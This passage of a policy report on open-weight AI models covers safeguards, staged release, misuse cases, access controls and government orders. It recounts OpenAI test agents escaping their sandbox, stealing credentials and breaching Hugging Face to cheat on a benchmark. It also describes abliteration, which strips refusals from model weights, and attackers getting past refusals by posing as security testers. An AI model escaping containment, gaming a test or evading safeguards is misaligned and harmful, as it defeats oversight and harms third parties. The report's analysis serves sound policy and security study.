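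| Training against modification | How to make a model forget something for good; how to plant false information about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop a model from using dangerous documents that a user supplies |
| Testing modified models | Which common tests to use; which modifications reveal the worst case; which attacks and defences matter most; how to check thousands of models |
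| Releasing in stages | How to keep part of a model on the developer's server without letting users reconstruct it; how to do so without slowing the model down; whether special hardware or encryption would help |
| Tracing models afterwards | How to mark a model so that the mark survives modification; how to tell which model descends from which; how to prove affordably how a developer trained a model |

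Some of these safeguards are far from a solution. Encryption that lets people run a model without seeing its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, while leading models are thousands of times larger. O'Brien and colleagues tried to plant false biology in their models, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether resistance to modification can ever be strong enough to seriously hinder misuse.

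Developers have reported little work on most of these problems. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss report described tests of a deliberately modified model. None mentioned staged release, tracing, or training models to resist modification. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

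### What developers should do before release

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 puts most of the work before release. Tse and colleagues ask developers to select training data with misuse in mind, and to estimate in advance how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before releasing the model, developers should attack it with every kind of modification an outsider might use, and judge it by the most dangerous version they can produce. Auditors should get full access to the weights and the model's internal calculations. If the data, training methods, tools or form of release change materially, the developer should test the affected parts again.

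The results place the model in one of three zones. A green model is acceptable even after hostile modification, so the developer may publish it. The developer should release a yellow model only in part or in stages, for example through a service or as a download for approved users. A red model poses a risk that the framework treats as unacceptable, such as a serious biological threat, and the developer should suspend its release. Tse and colleagues want an open model to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They do not give a number, but recommend an overall judgement that includes how well society could cope with misuse.

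They leave out the risk that AI escapes human control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Lessig and others who fear modified copies would disagree, and there could hardly be much evidence until someone had released a model capable of escaping.

The framework's example of a staged release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. Vetted security companies tested it first, then a wider group got access through a service, and Z.ai released the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time, but the version that anyone can now download still has the hacking ability that outside evaluators measured. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that many of the restrictions for yellow models stop working once the weights are public. Such a model is safe to publish only if its safeguards can survive modification or society's defences have improved by then. No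 safeguard against the use of a model for hacking has yet survived modification, so a developer planning a staged release should decide in advance which defences must be in place before it releases the weights.

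## What people have done with open models

In July 2026 Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in, which is the best-documented case of such a model helping a defender. The evidence on other uses, good and bad, is less complete because nobody can watch what people do with models they run on their own computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attackers were OpenAI's own models. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn known security flaws into working attacks. The models ran as agents, able to use tools and work on a task over many steps. According to OpenAI (2026), it had switched off the filters applied to ordinary customers and was relying on a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct access to the internet. The agents could install software only through a go-between program called Artifactory.

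On 9 July an agent took control of the machine that hosted its sandbox and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Agents then guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models, might hold the answers to the test. They used a sandbox on the cloud service Modal as their base. A Modal customer had left it open, so anyone on the internet could run code there, according to Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026).

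According to OpenAI's later technical report, on 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory. Hugging Face's servers process new datasets automatically, and the next day an agent uploaded one that made a server return some of its passwords. Other datasets made the servers run the agents' commands. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the programs that process datasets, gained administrator access to a connected group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

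Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions in a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem to relate to the test they were trying to cheat on.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the models. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that a team at the company had seen models reach the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm that staff traced to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and learned this from OpenAI four days later. Schneier asks why the American government has not charged OpenAI with computer crime.

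### Why Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort real alarms from the daily noise, had flagged the intrusion. To find out what the attacker had done, the company wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys, reconstruct the timeline, and list every password the attacker had touched.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading models through their developers' services. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's. After the requests were blocked, Hugging Face ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours, and the company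 estimates it would usually have taken days. GLM-5.2 also helped the company decipher most of the commands the agents had encrypted.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Hugging Face was more careful, writing that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

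Hugging Face's position makes more sense. A safeguard that blocks one defender may also block many attackers, and we can't tell how many from one incident. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that OpenAI's safeguards refused a hacker's requests and that OpenAI then disabled the account suspected to be the hacker's. Removing the safeguards for everybody would have helped this hacker as well as Hugging Face.

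Hugging Face made the estimate of hours instead of days itself, and nobody repeated the work with another tool. The company also makes its money from open models. But it had little reason to invent the refusals, and it reported the unflattering fact that an attacker spent a weekend inside its systems.

### Would trusted access have served as well?

Trusted access could have dealt with the refusals. OpenAI had a programme that gave vetted defenders fewer restrictions, and it admitted Hugging Face after the break-in. But the vetting has to happen before an attack, because a victim cannot wait for an identity check. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders also cannot risk a provider flagging their account during an incident.

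Vetting would not have kept the logs private either. The logs contained passwords that still worked, and to use a hosted model, Hugging Face would have had to send the logs to another company. If it had chosen OpenAI, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose models were attacking it, although neither company knew this at the time. A developer could install a closed model on a trusted customer's machines, but it would then rely on the customer to protect the weights.

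So holding the weights gave this defender an advantage over using even a well-run service. GLM-5.2 was good enough, even though it was about four months behind the leading closed models at hacking. The incident therefore supports keeping a competent open model available to the public much more strongly than it supports publishing each new model as soon as it exists.

The Hugging Face case is also weak evidence about small organisations, because Hugging Face had powerful computers and staff who could quickly build a system of AI agents. One reader commenting on its announcement asked whether a victim with ordinary hardware could do the same with a much smaller model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small workstations, but a hospital would still need someone to set them up. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams not to assume that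 their tools will work on real attack material. A hospital could test its chosen model in an afternoon by giving it the logs of an old attack.

Defenders can get some help without having a model's weights. Axios reported in August that Z.ai offers to use one of its models to scan open-source projects for flaws. The projects' code is already public, so confidentiality hardly matters.

### Adaptation in Basque and in medicine

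Basque has fewer than a million native speakers, so a commercial developer has little reason to build a model around it. *Latxa* (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024) describes models made by training Meta's Llama 2 further on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque text. The largest, with 70 billion weights, did far better than the earlier open models tested. It rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on questions from official language exams but did worse than GPT-4 Turbo on reading comprehension and general knowledge.

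Adapting Llama 2 to small languages required access to its weights, because commercial fine-tuning services are meant for much smaller changes. It did not require a leading model, since Llama 2 was already well behind GPT-4 Turbo. The gains may not last, because closed models are improving in small languages too.

Wiest, Ferber and colleagues (2024) tested a use much closer to what a hospital needs when it cannot send its records out. In *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, they ran Llama 2 on local machines to find signs of advanced liver disease in 500 patient histories, and compared its answers with those of three medical experts. The model identified every patient with cirrhosis and correctly cleared 96% of those without it. But it missed about a quarter of the patients with confusion, a dangerous complication.

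The researchers changed the model's instructions but not its weights, so the advantage of an open model here was privacy. They used old records from a research database, so nobody's treatment depended on the result. Before relying on such a system, a hospital would want to know how often doctors noticed the missed cases.

### Savings from open models

The largest estimate of economic benefit comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). The paper studies OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to models from many companies and handles just under 1% of the market. On OpenRouter, closed models processed 80% of the tokens and earned more than 95% of the revenue, although open models cost about 84% less and usually matched a new closed model's test scores within three to six months.

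Nagle and Yue looked for cases where a customer had paid for a closed model although an open one was cheaper and better on standard tests. If all of these customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%, saving between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. Nagle and Yue applied the same proportion to a market worth an estimated $35.1 billion to get their main estimate, a possible saving of $24.8 billion a year. Other methods and market estimates give totals from about $20 billion to $48 billion.

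In theory, customers could have saved this money. Some may have had good reasons to pay more, such as a closed model's reliability, the cost of rewriting their software or distrust of Chinese developers. Test scores also leave out much of what matters in daily use. Nagle and Yue estimated what open models were already saving people by calculating what it would have cost existing users to switch to closed ones. The result was between $350 million and $1.23 billion, a small fraction of the headline figure.

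Customers have since started using open models much more, at least on OpenRouter, where the investor Tunguz puts their share of tokens at 69.1% in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. This may overstate the change in the wider market, because developers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily and most companies can't. But it suggests that customers have already made some of the savings that economists identified in 2025.

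Hardly any of these customers have a copy of the model's weights. They send requests to a hosting company, just as they would with a closed model, and pay less because several companies compete to run the same model. A developer could create some of that competition by licensing its weights to a dozen hosts without publishing them, but it would have little reason to, since the competition would cut into its revenue.

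### Flaws that outsiders found with the weights

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote less secure programs when told they were for an industrial control system in Tibet. The share with serious security flaws rose from about 19% to 27%, although the location had nothing to do with the task. CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy of the model so that the filters on DeepSeek's own service would not affect the results.

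A buyer could have found this pattern through a service, but would not have known whether the model or a filter was responsible. CrowdStrike did not find out why it happens. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have had side effects, but nobody outside DeepSeek can check this without the training data.

The search company Perplexity had already tried to repair a related fault. In February 2025 it published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. It identified about 300 censored topics and collected some 40,000 prompts for the retraining. In Perplexity's own tests, the new version answered the questions and was still as good at mathematics. An outside company could make this repair only because it had the model's weights. However, Perplexity was looking for censored answers, so its tests could have missed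 a fault in the code that the model wrote.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked both open and closed models to choose job applicants for interview. When they added realistic details about the company, every model became biased, with differences of up to 12 percentage points between groups. The models favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men. Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help.

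Access through a service was enough for the researchers to find this bias in closed models. To correct it, they identified the patterns in a model's activations that correspond to race and sex and neutralised them while the model was running, which they could do only with the open models. The gap usually fell below one point, with little harm to the model's other abilities. An auditor with supervised access could test the same correction on a closed model, but an employer who uses that model would have to wait for its developer to adopt it.

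Some faults show up only in the training data. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image models. He found links to more than a thousand confirmed pictures of child sexual abuse. LAION, which published the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Supporters of openness hope flaws will be found and fixed in this way, but people still had copies of the models trained on the old list.

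In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depends largely on one pattern in the activations. If someone edits the weights to remove that pattern, the model stops refusing and otherwise works much as before. The finding helped researchers understand how shallow refusal training is, but it also gave everyone else an easy way to undo that training.

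### Models that no longer refuse

People call this kind of edit "abliteration". Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The edit used to take a specialist, but a free program called Heretic now does it with two lines of instructions, sometimes within minutes.

The count shows how easy it has become to make such models, but a model that nobody downloads counts as much as a popular one, and many may be versions of the same few originals. NPR found only anecdotes about how people use the models. Several people said they had made pornography with them. Someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have asked an "uncensored" model how much explosive would destroy a building. On a crime forum, one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted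 to make scam calls. None of these anecdotes shows that an attack or a fraud took place.

These models also have legitimate uses. Police can use them to simulate a terrorist's planning, and security researchers can use them to study malicious code without being refused, as Hugging Face needed to do. Samuel Hunter, a psychologist who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that how cheerfully some of these models praise a bomb plot disturbs him more than the information they give. His worry about a lonely user is harder to weigh against the benefits.

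### Sexual abuse imagery

The clearest harm from open models so far has come from image generators. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, counted 20,254 AI-generated pictures posted to one dark-web forum in a month. It examined about half of them and judged nearly 3,000 illegal under British law. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make such pictures offline, where no company would detect them.

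Closed models can also do this kind of damage when their developers are careless. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's closed chatbot Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group could base its estimate on a sample because Grok had been posting its pictures publicly on X. After an outcry xAI restricted the feature, which nobody can do for an image generator on an offender's own computer.

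### Cyberattacks with open and closed models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers got round Claude's refusals by pretending to be security testers. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic closed the accounts.

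The hacker that Unit 42 studied, who works in Zhuhai, China, tried several models and settled on DeepSeek. In May 2026 an agent running on DeepSeek looked for computers with known flaws, downloaded published attack code and tried it. In one attempt it sampled about 100 addresses from a list of some 25,000, found three machines with vulnerable software and failed to break into any of them. The hacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

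DeepSeek's weights are public, but the hacker used the model through DeepSeek's own paid service. The company could in principle have noticed the attacks and closed the account, as OpenAI did with an account it linked to this campaign. Publishing the weights made no obvious difference here. The hacker may well have moved to DeepSeek because its service had looser safeguards, but that would be a problem with how the company runs its service.

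A more successful attack hit Taiwan's government in the first four days of July 2026. The Israeli security company Dream made it public in August. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems, got into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They guessed passwords from employees' identifiers and solved the puzzles websites use to block bots. The attack also spread to a nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed hackers had combined AI agents with conventional methods.

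The open-source parts of this attack that Tenable names, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, are frameworks, programs that let a model use tools and divide a task among several agents. They can work with closed models as well as open ones. Some news stories nevertheless presented this as an attack by open-source models. TechRadar wrote that the hackers had used eight of them, but eight was the number of agents working at the same time. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the hackers got past the safeguards by describing the work as authorised security testing. An abliterated model would have done the work without this claim, so they were probably using either a hosted service or an open model with its refusals intact.

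| Attack | Model, and how the attackers reached it | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage reported in November 2025 | Claude, through Anthropic's service | Anthropic noticed it and published a report |
| The hacker in Zhuhai, May 2026 | DeepSeek, through DeepSeek's service | The hacker's own AI agent exposed the files |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Tenable names the frameworks but no model | Dream found an archive of the attackers' files online |
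| Hugging Face, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, inside OpenAI | Hugging Face detected it, and OpenAI later recognised its own models |

None of these is a confirmed case of attackers running a downloaded model on their own machines. The last column of the table suggests a reason for this, so the lack of confirmed cases may not show that open weights add little to the danger.

### Why the counts mislead

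Anthropic could report the espionage campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its computers. If they had used a downloaded model, no company would have had a record of those requests. The hacker in Zhuhai was discovered because the agent opened the entire home directory to the internet when asked to share some files. Dream learned about the Taiwan case from files left online. Trend Micro used leaked conversations to describe how an AI agent helped hackers break into six Mexican government bodies in the winter of 2025–26. A more careful attacker with a local model would leave investigators very little to find.

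Even when a victim notices an attack, the traces may not show which model was used. Hugging Face had thousands of the agents' commands but could not tell whether they came from an open or a closed model until OpenAI admitted responsibility.

Published cases could understate the misuse of open models relative to closed ones. Suppose 1,000 criminals misuse closed services and another 1,000 misuse open models on their own machines. Providers catch 200 of those using their services and publish reports on 20, while investigators trace five of those using local models. The public record then contains four times as many cases for closed models, although misuse is equally common.

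The record can also err in the other direction. Reporters may call an attack "open-source" because of its framework, as happened with Taiwan. Closed providers choose which cases to publish, and a company that wants limits on open models has a reason to stress how AI can be misused. If most people use closed services, most misuse may happen there even if a typical user of an open model is more likely to be a criminal. Bengio and colleagues conclude that harms such as AI-assisted fraud and intimate images made without consent are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

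Benefits go uncounted for much the same reasons. Nagle and Yue left out models that people run locally or have fine-tuned, the two uses that depend most on having the weights. They think the value of open models as a basis for further work may exceed the savings they measured. A hospital that quietly corrects a dosing error in its own assistant does not appear in market data, and Gladstein's dissident has good reason to hide what she does. On the other hand, people tend to publish their successful adaptations and rarely report the attempts they abandon.

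The harms of open models would be easier to assess if investigators who find that an attacker used AI reported which model it was, whether the attacker held the weights, and whether anyone had removed the model's refusals. Unit 42 recorded how the hacker it studied accessed each model, which helps readers distinguish a failure of DeepSeek's service from a consequence of publishing DeepSeek's weights.

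## What laws and access schemes have done

During 2026, governments and AI companies cut off access to some models, released others in stages and let an outside group inspect a developer's research. The results offer weaker evidence about restriction and openness than a controlled test would, because several things usually changed at once and nobody can observe how the summer would have gone without the policy.

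### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing programme for leading AI models. The Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it.

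On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered the company's own foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

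Both sides can cite this episode. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and withdrew it immediately, which no developer could do with an open-weight model. But a hospital whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have lost that assistant without warning at the start of a weekend. The hospital could have switched to one of Anthropic's older models, which stayed available, if someone had been there to test it.

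The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the technique added almost no risk. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

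Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by Stamos, asking the government to reverse its decision. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports their fear that developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that any fix would make the model less useful for defence. She was at least partly right, because Anthropic's new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

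The order's benefits are harder to identify, because an attack it prevented would leave no trace. It probably prevented few attacks of the kind Amazon demonstrated, since other models could help with those just as well. It may have done more to address the concern, reported by Axios, that China might get access to Mythos, because it cut off everyone's access for a while.

### Security fears or a feud

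Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the model had not seriously alarmed the government. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over the limits the company wanted on military uses of Claude, and the order may have been another way to hurt it. If so, the episode is weak evidence of how a government would normally restrict a dangerous model.

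The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that the feud is not the full explanation. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. Officials approved a broad launch about two weeks later. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic but still faced limits, though through a request rather than an order. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

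Think tanks that seldom agree called the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary order had always amounted to compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress, well to its left, describes a framework that the administration reportedly completed in early August and then refused to publish. The Center imagines a president giving one party's campaign early access to a new model, or holding back a competitor of a company in which his family has invested. It doesn't show that either has happened, but secret rules would make such abuses hard for outsiders to detect.

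The Center accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and asks for disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing scheme to include free-speech protections. The encryption rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in the 1990s were public, so he could read them.

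### The shift to Chinese models

The June order may have pushed customers towards open models, many of which are Chinese. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described the order as an opportunity for the free model that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released that month. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music start-up, told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that losing Fable 5 made him see open models as an alternative.

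Figures from the request-routing service OpenRouter seem to support this. According to Dawn, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Fortune (2026) reports that American models fell from about 70% of traffic to about 30% in a year. By mid-July, Chinese models were processing 58% of the tokens that American companies sent through the service.

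But the shift began well before the order. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* traces it to February. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, a French analysis of a year's data, shows Chinese models ahead almost every day from 19 March. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* gives figures for November, long after Fable 5 had returned.

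| Period | Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% on average | The Decoder |
| From 8 February 2026 | More than 30% every week | The Decoder |
| From 19 March 2026 | Ahead of American models almost every day | Journal du Net |
| July 2026, after the order | Up to nearly two-thirds | Journal du Net |
| Week ending 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | Yicai Global |

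Price explains much of the change. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less, and the start-up Lindy said it saved millions by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. New models also contributed. DeepSeek's V4, released in late April, made the company the most used developer on OpenRouter by June. Journal du Net calculated that free versions accounted for only about 10% of the traffic, so most customers were paying for Chinese models.

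Total traffic also grew about 18-fold, from 21 trillion tokens a month in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion in August 2026. If the American share fell from 70% to 30% over that time, American models still processed seven or eight times as many tokens as before. Customers mostly seem to have sent new work to Chinese models while continuing to use American ones.

The order may have sped up a change already under way, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of GLM-5.2, which appeared the same month. A better test would compare companies that had relied on Fable 5 with similar companies that had not. It would also need data from outside OpenRouter, because many large companies buy directly from developers or through cloud providers.

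Switching to an open model only partly protects most OpenRouter customers, because they do not hold the weights. If one host withdraws, others can run the same model, but a government could order every host in its territory to stop. Only customers with their own copy of the weights could then keep using the model.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public could get anything as good at hacking. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements.

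The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but that count doesn't show what the new model added. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* gives a more useful comparison. Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities after checking Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of Firefox 148. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, 400 of them serious, and reported fewer false alarms than human testers produce.

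Repairs have been slower. Anthropic wrote in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that progress was now limited by checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He could be right about that, because the large advantage Mythos showed in later tests was in turning flaws into working attacks, which is a different skill.

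Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger of results against Anthropic's claim that 421 flaws had been fixed in the original software, and found inconsistencies. For example, the main ledger contained 82 entries from one public catalogue of vulnerabilities, while a separate list of entries from that catalogue contained 70. VulnCheck suspects that an AI system helped to compile the ledger and that nobody checked it properly, though it still considers such systems very valuable for finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but much less reason to be unclear about which flaws have been fixed.

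Glasswing favours organisations whose software many others depend on. This is sensible, because a repair to Firefox protects everyone who installs the update, including a small water company that never applied for access. But Mozilla will not find mistakes in how that company set up its pumps. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and Glasswing had admitted about 200 organisations of all kinds by June.

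The June order then made nationality a condition of access. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. TheZvi noted in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that "more than 100 American institutions" had it back while ordinary people still had neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. Glasswing's foreign partners had passed Anthropic's checks but lost access because of where they came from, and they were still waiting to get it back when the controls ended.

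### Two weeks' notice for GLM-5.3

Z.ai also gave defenders early access, but only briefly. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after security assessments. Selected partners could use the model in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral observer. Still, the delay was a change from publishing a model on the day it is announced.

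The two-week delay was short for repairing software. At the average pace of repair that Google's Project Zero measured in 2021, a partner who found a flaw on the first day would have waited until more than five weeks after the weights came out for a patch. Glasswing's partners, at least, had had a similar model since April. Everyone else had only the two weeks' warning and whatever they had learned from Glasswing's published results.

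Z.ai also said that only verified users would get GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions. It can enforce that on its own service, but people who download the model don't need to be verified. The scheme therefore delayed public access but did not work as trusted access, because vetted users lost their advantage when the public got the weights.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the model's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such hacking skills would probably speed up attacks. The article suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3's weak results in joint British and American tests, but GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than Kimi K3. Nobody has yet tested Brockman's prediction, which would require measuring whether attacks increased after the weights came out.

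### An inspection with the evidence removed

In the autumn Anthropic let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, use internal data to judge how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

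This is some evidence that supervised inspection can work. Outsiders saw data they could not have got from a chatbot or published weights, and they contradicted the company that had invited them. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but a company protecting a commercial lead would say the same, and readers cannot tell how much each reason counted. A second inspector, not chosen by Anthropic, could read the missing passages and report whether the redactions went further than necessary.

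Anthropic could also have refused the inspection, and the vendor of a hospital's faulty assistant could refuse one too, unless the law or a contract required it.

| Scheme | Who chose | Who got access | Who went without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government | Nobody at first, then selected American organisations | The public, until 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI, at the government's request | A small group of partners | The public, until July |
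| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, and the government too from June | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Most small organisations |
| GLM-5.3's early access | Z.ai | Vetted security partners | Everyone else, for about two weeks |
| METR's assessment | Anthropic | METR | The public, which saw a redacted report |

In every case, those choosing who got access had an interest in the outcome. A developer that has to pick 50 partners quickly benefits from knowing the largest software companies well, but relying on those ties favours organisations that already have security staff and contacts. A fairer scheme would publish its criteria, reserve places for small organisations and let an outside body hear appeals. Hugging Face's experience in July showed that such a scheme would also need to vet applicants before an attack.

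### The right to compute

Montana's 2025 *Right to Compute Act* requires state and local authorities to have a compelling interest before they restrict people's use of computing. It defines this as an interest "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include acting against fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances caused by data centres.

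Suppose Montana banned its residents from possessing a model that could help someone design a pandemic virus. Preventing a pandemic is surely a compelling interest, but a court might ask why the state had not first screened DNA orders or punished misuse, since both would leave honest owners alone. A ban on a model that is good at hacking would be even harder to defend, because many people use such models for ordinary programming. The test therefore pushes the state towards regulating what people do with a model.

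However, the act protects only lawful purposes, and the same legislature decides what is lawful. The act also counts a rule as a restriction only if it limits the "common or intended use" of a computing resource. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on kidney cases is a common use, but the state could argue that removing the model's refusals is neither common nor intended. A later legislature can also amend or repeal the act, because it is an ordinary statute.

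*Right to compute* (2025) is in a chapter of the Montana Code Annotated on state agencies' actions affecting private property, and the act probably has most force against agencies and local councils. It could not have helped a Montanan who lost access to Fable 5 in June, because the order came from the federal government. The act also calls for a risk management policy from organisations that use certain AI systems to control critical infrastructure. The bill's title indicates that this replaced an earlier plan to require a way of shutting the AI down.

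A proposed amendment to New Hampshire's constitution would have gone further. LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute* (2025) says the amendment would provide that individuals' right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". As part of the constitution, it would have bound the legislature, and its title includes no exception for compelling interests. The state's House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026. Because voice votes aren't counted, it is unclear how close the vote was or whether the missing exception led to the defeat.

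### Legal protection for outside testers

Since 1998, American law has forbidden people to break the digital locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. Supporters of AI research asked for one that would cover people who test generative models for bias and similar faults. The Office recommended against it in October 2024, concluding that the researchers' main problems came from companies' terms of use and account bans, which an exemption would not change.

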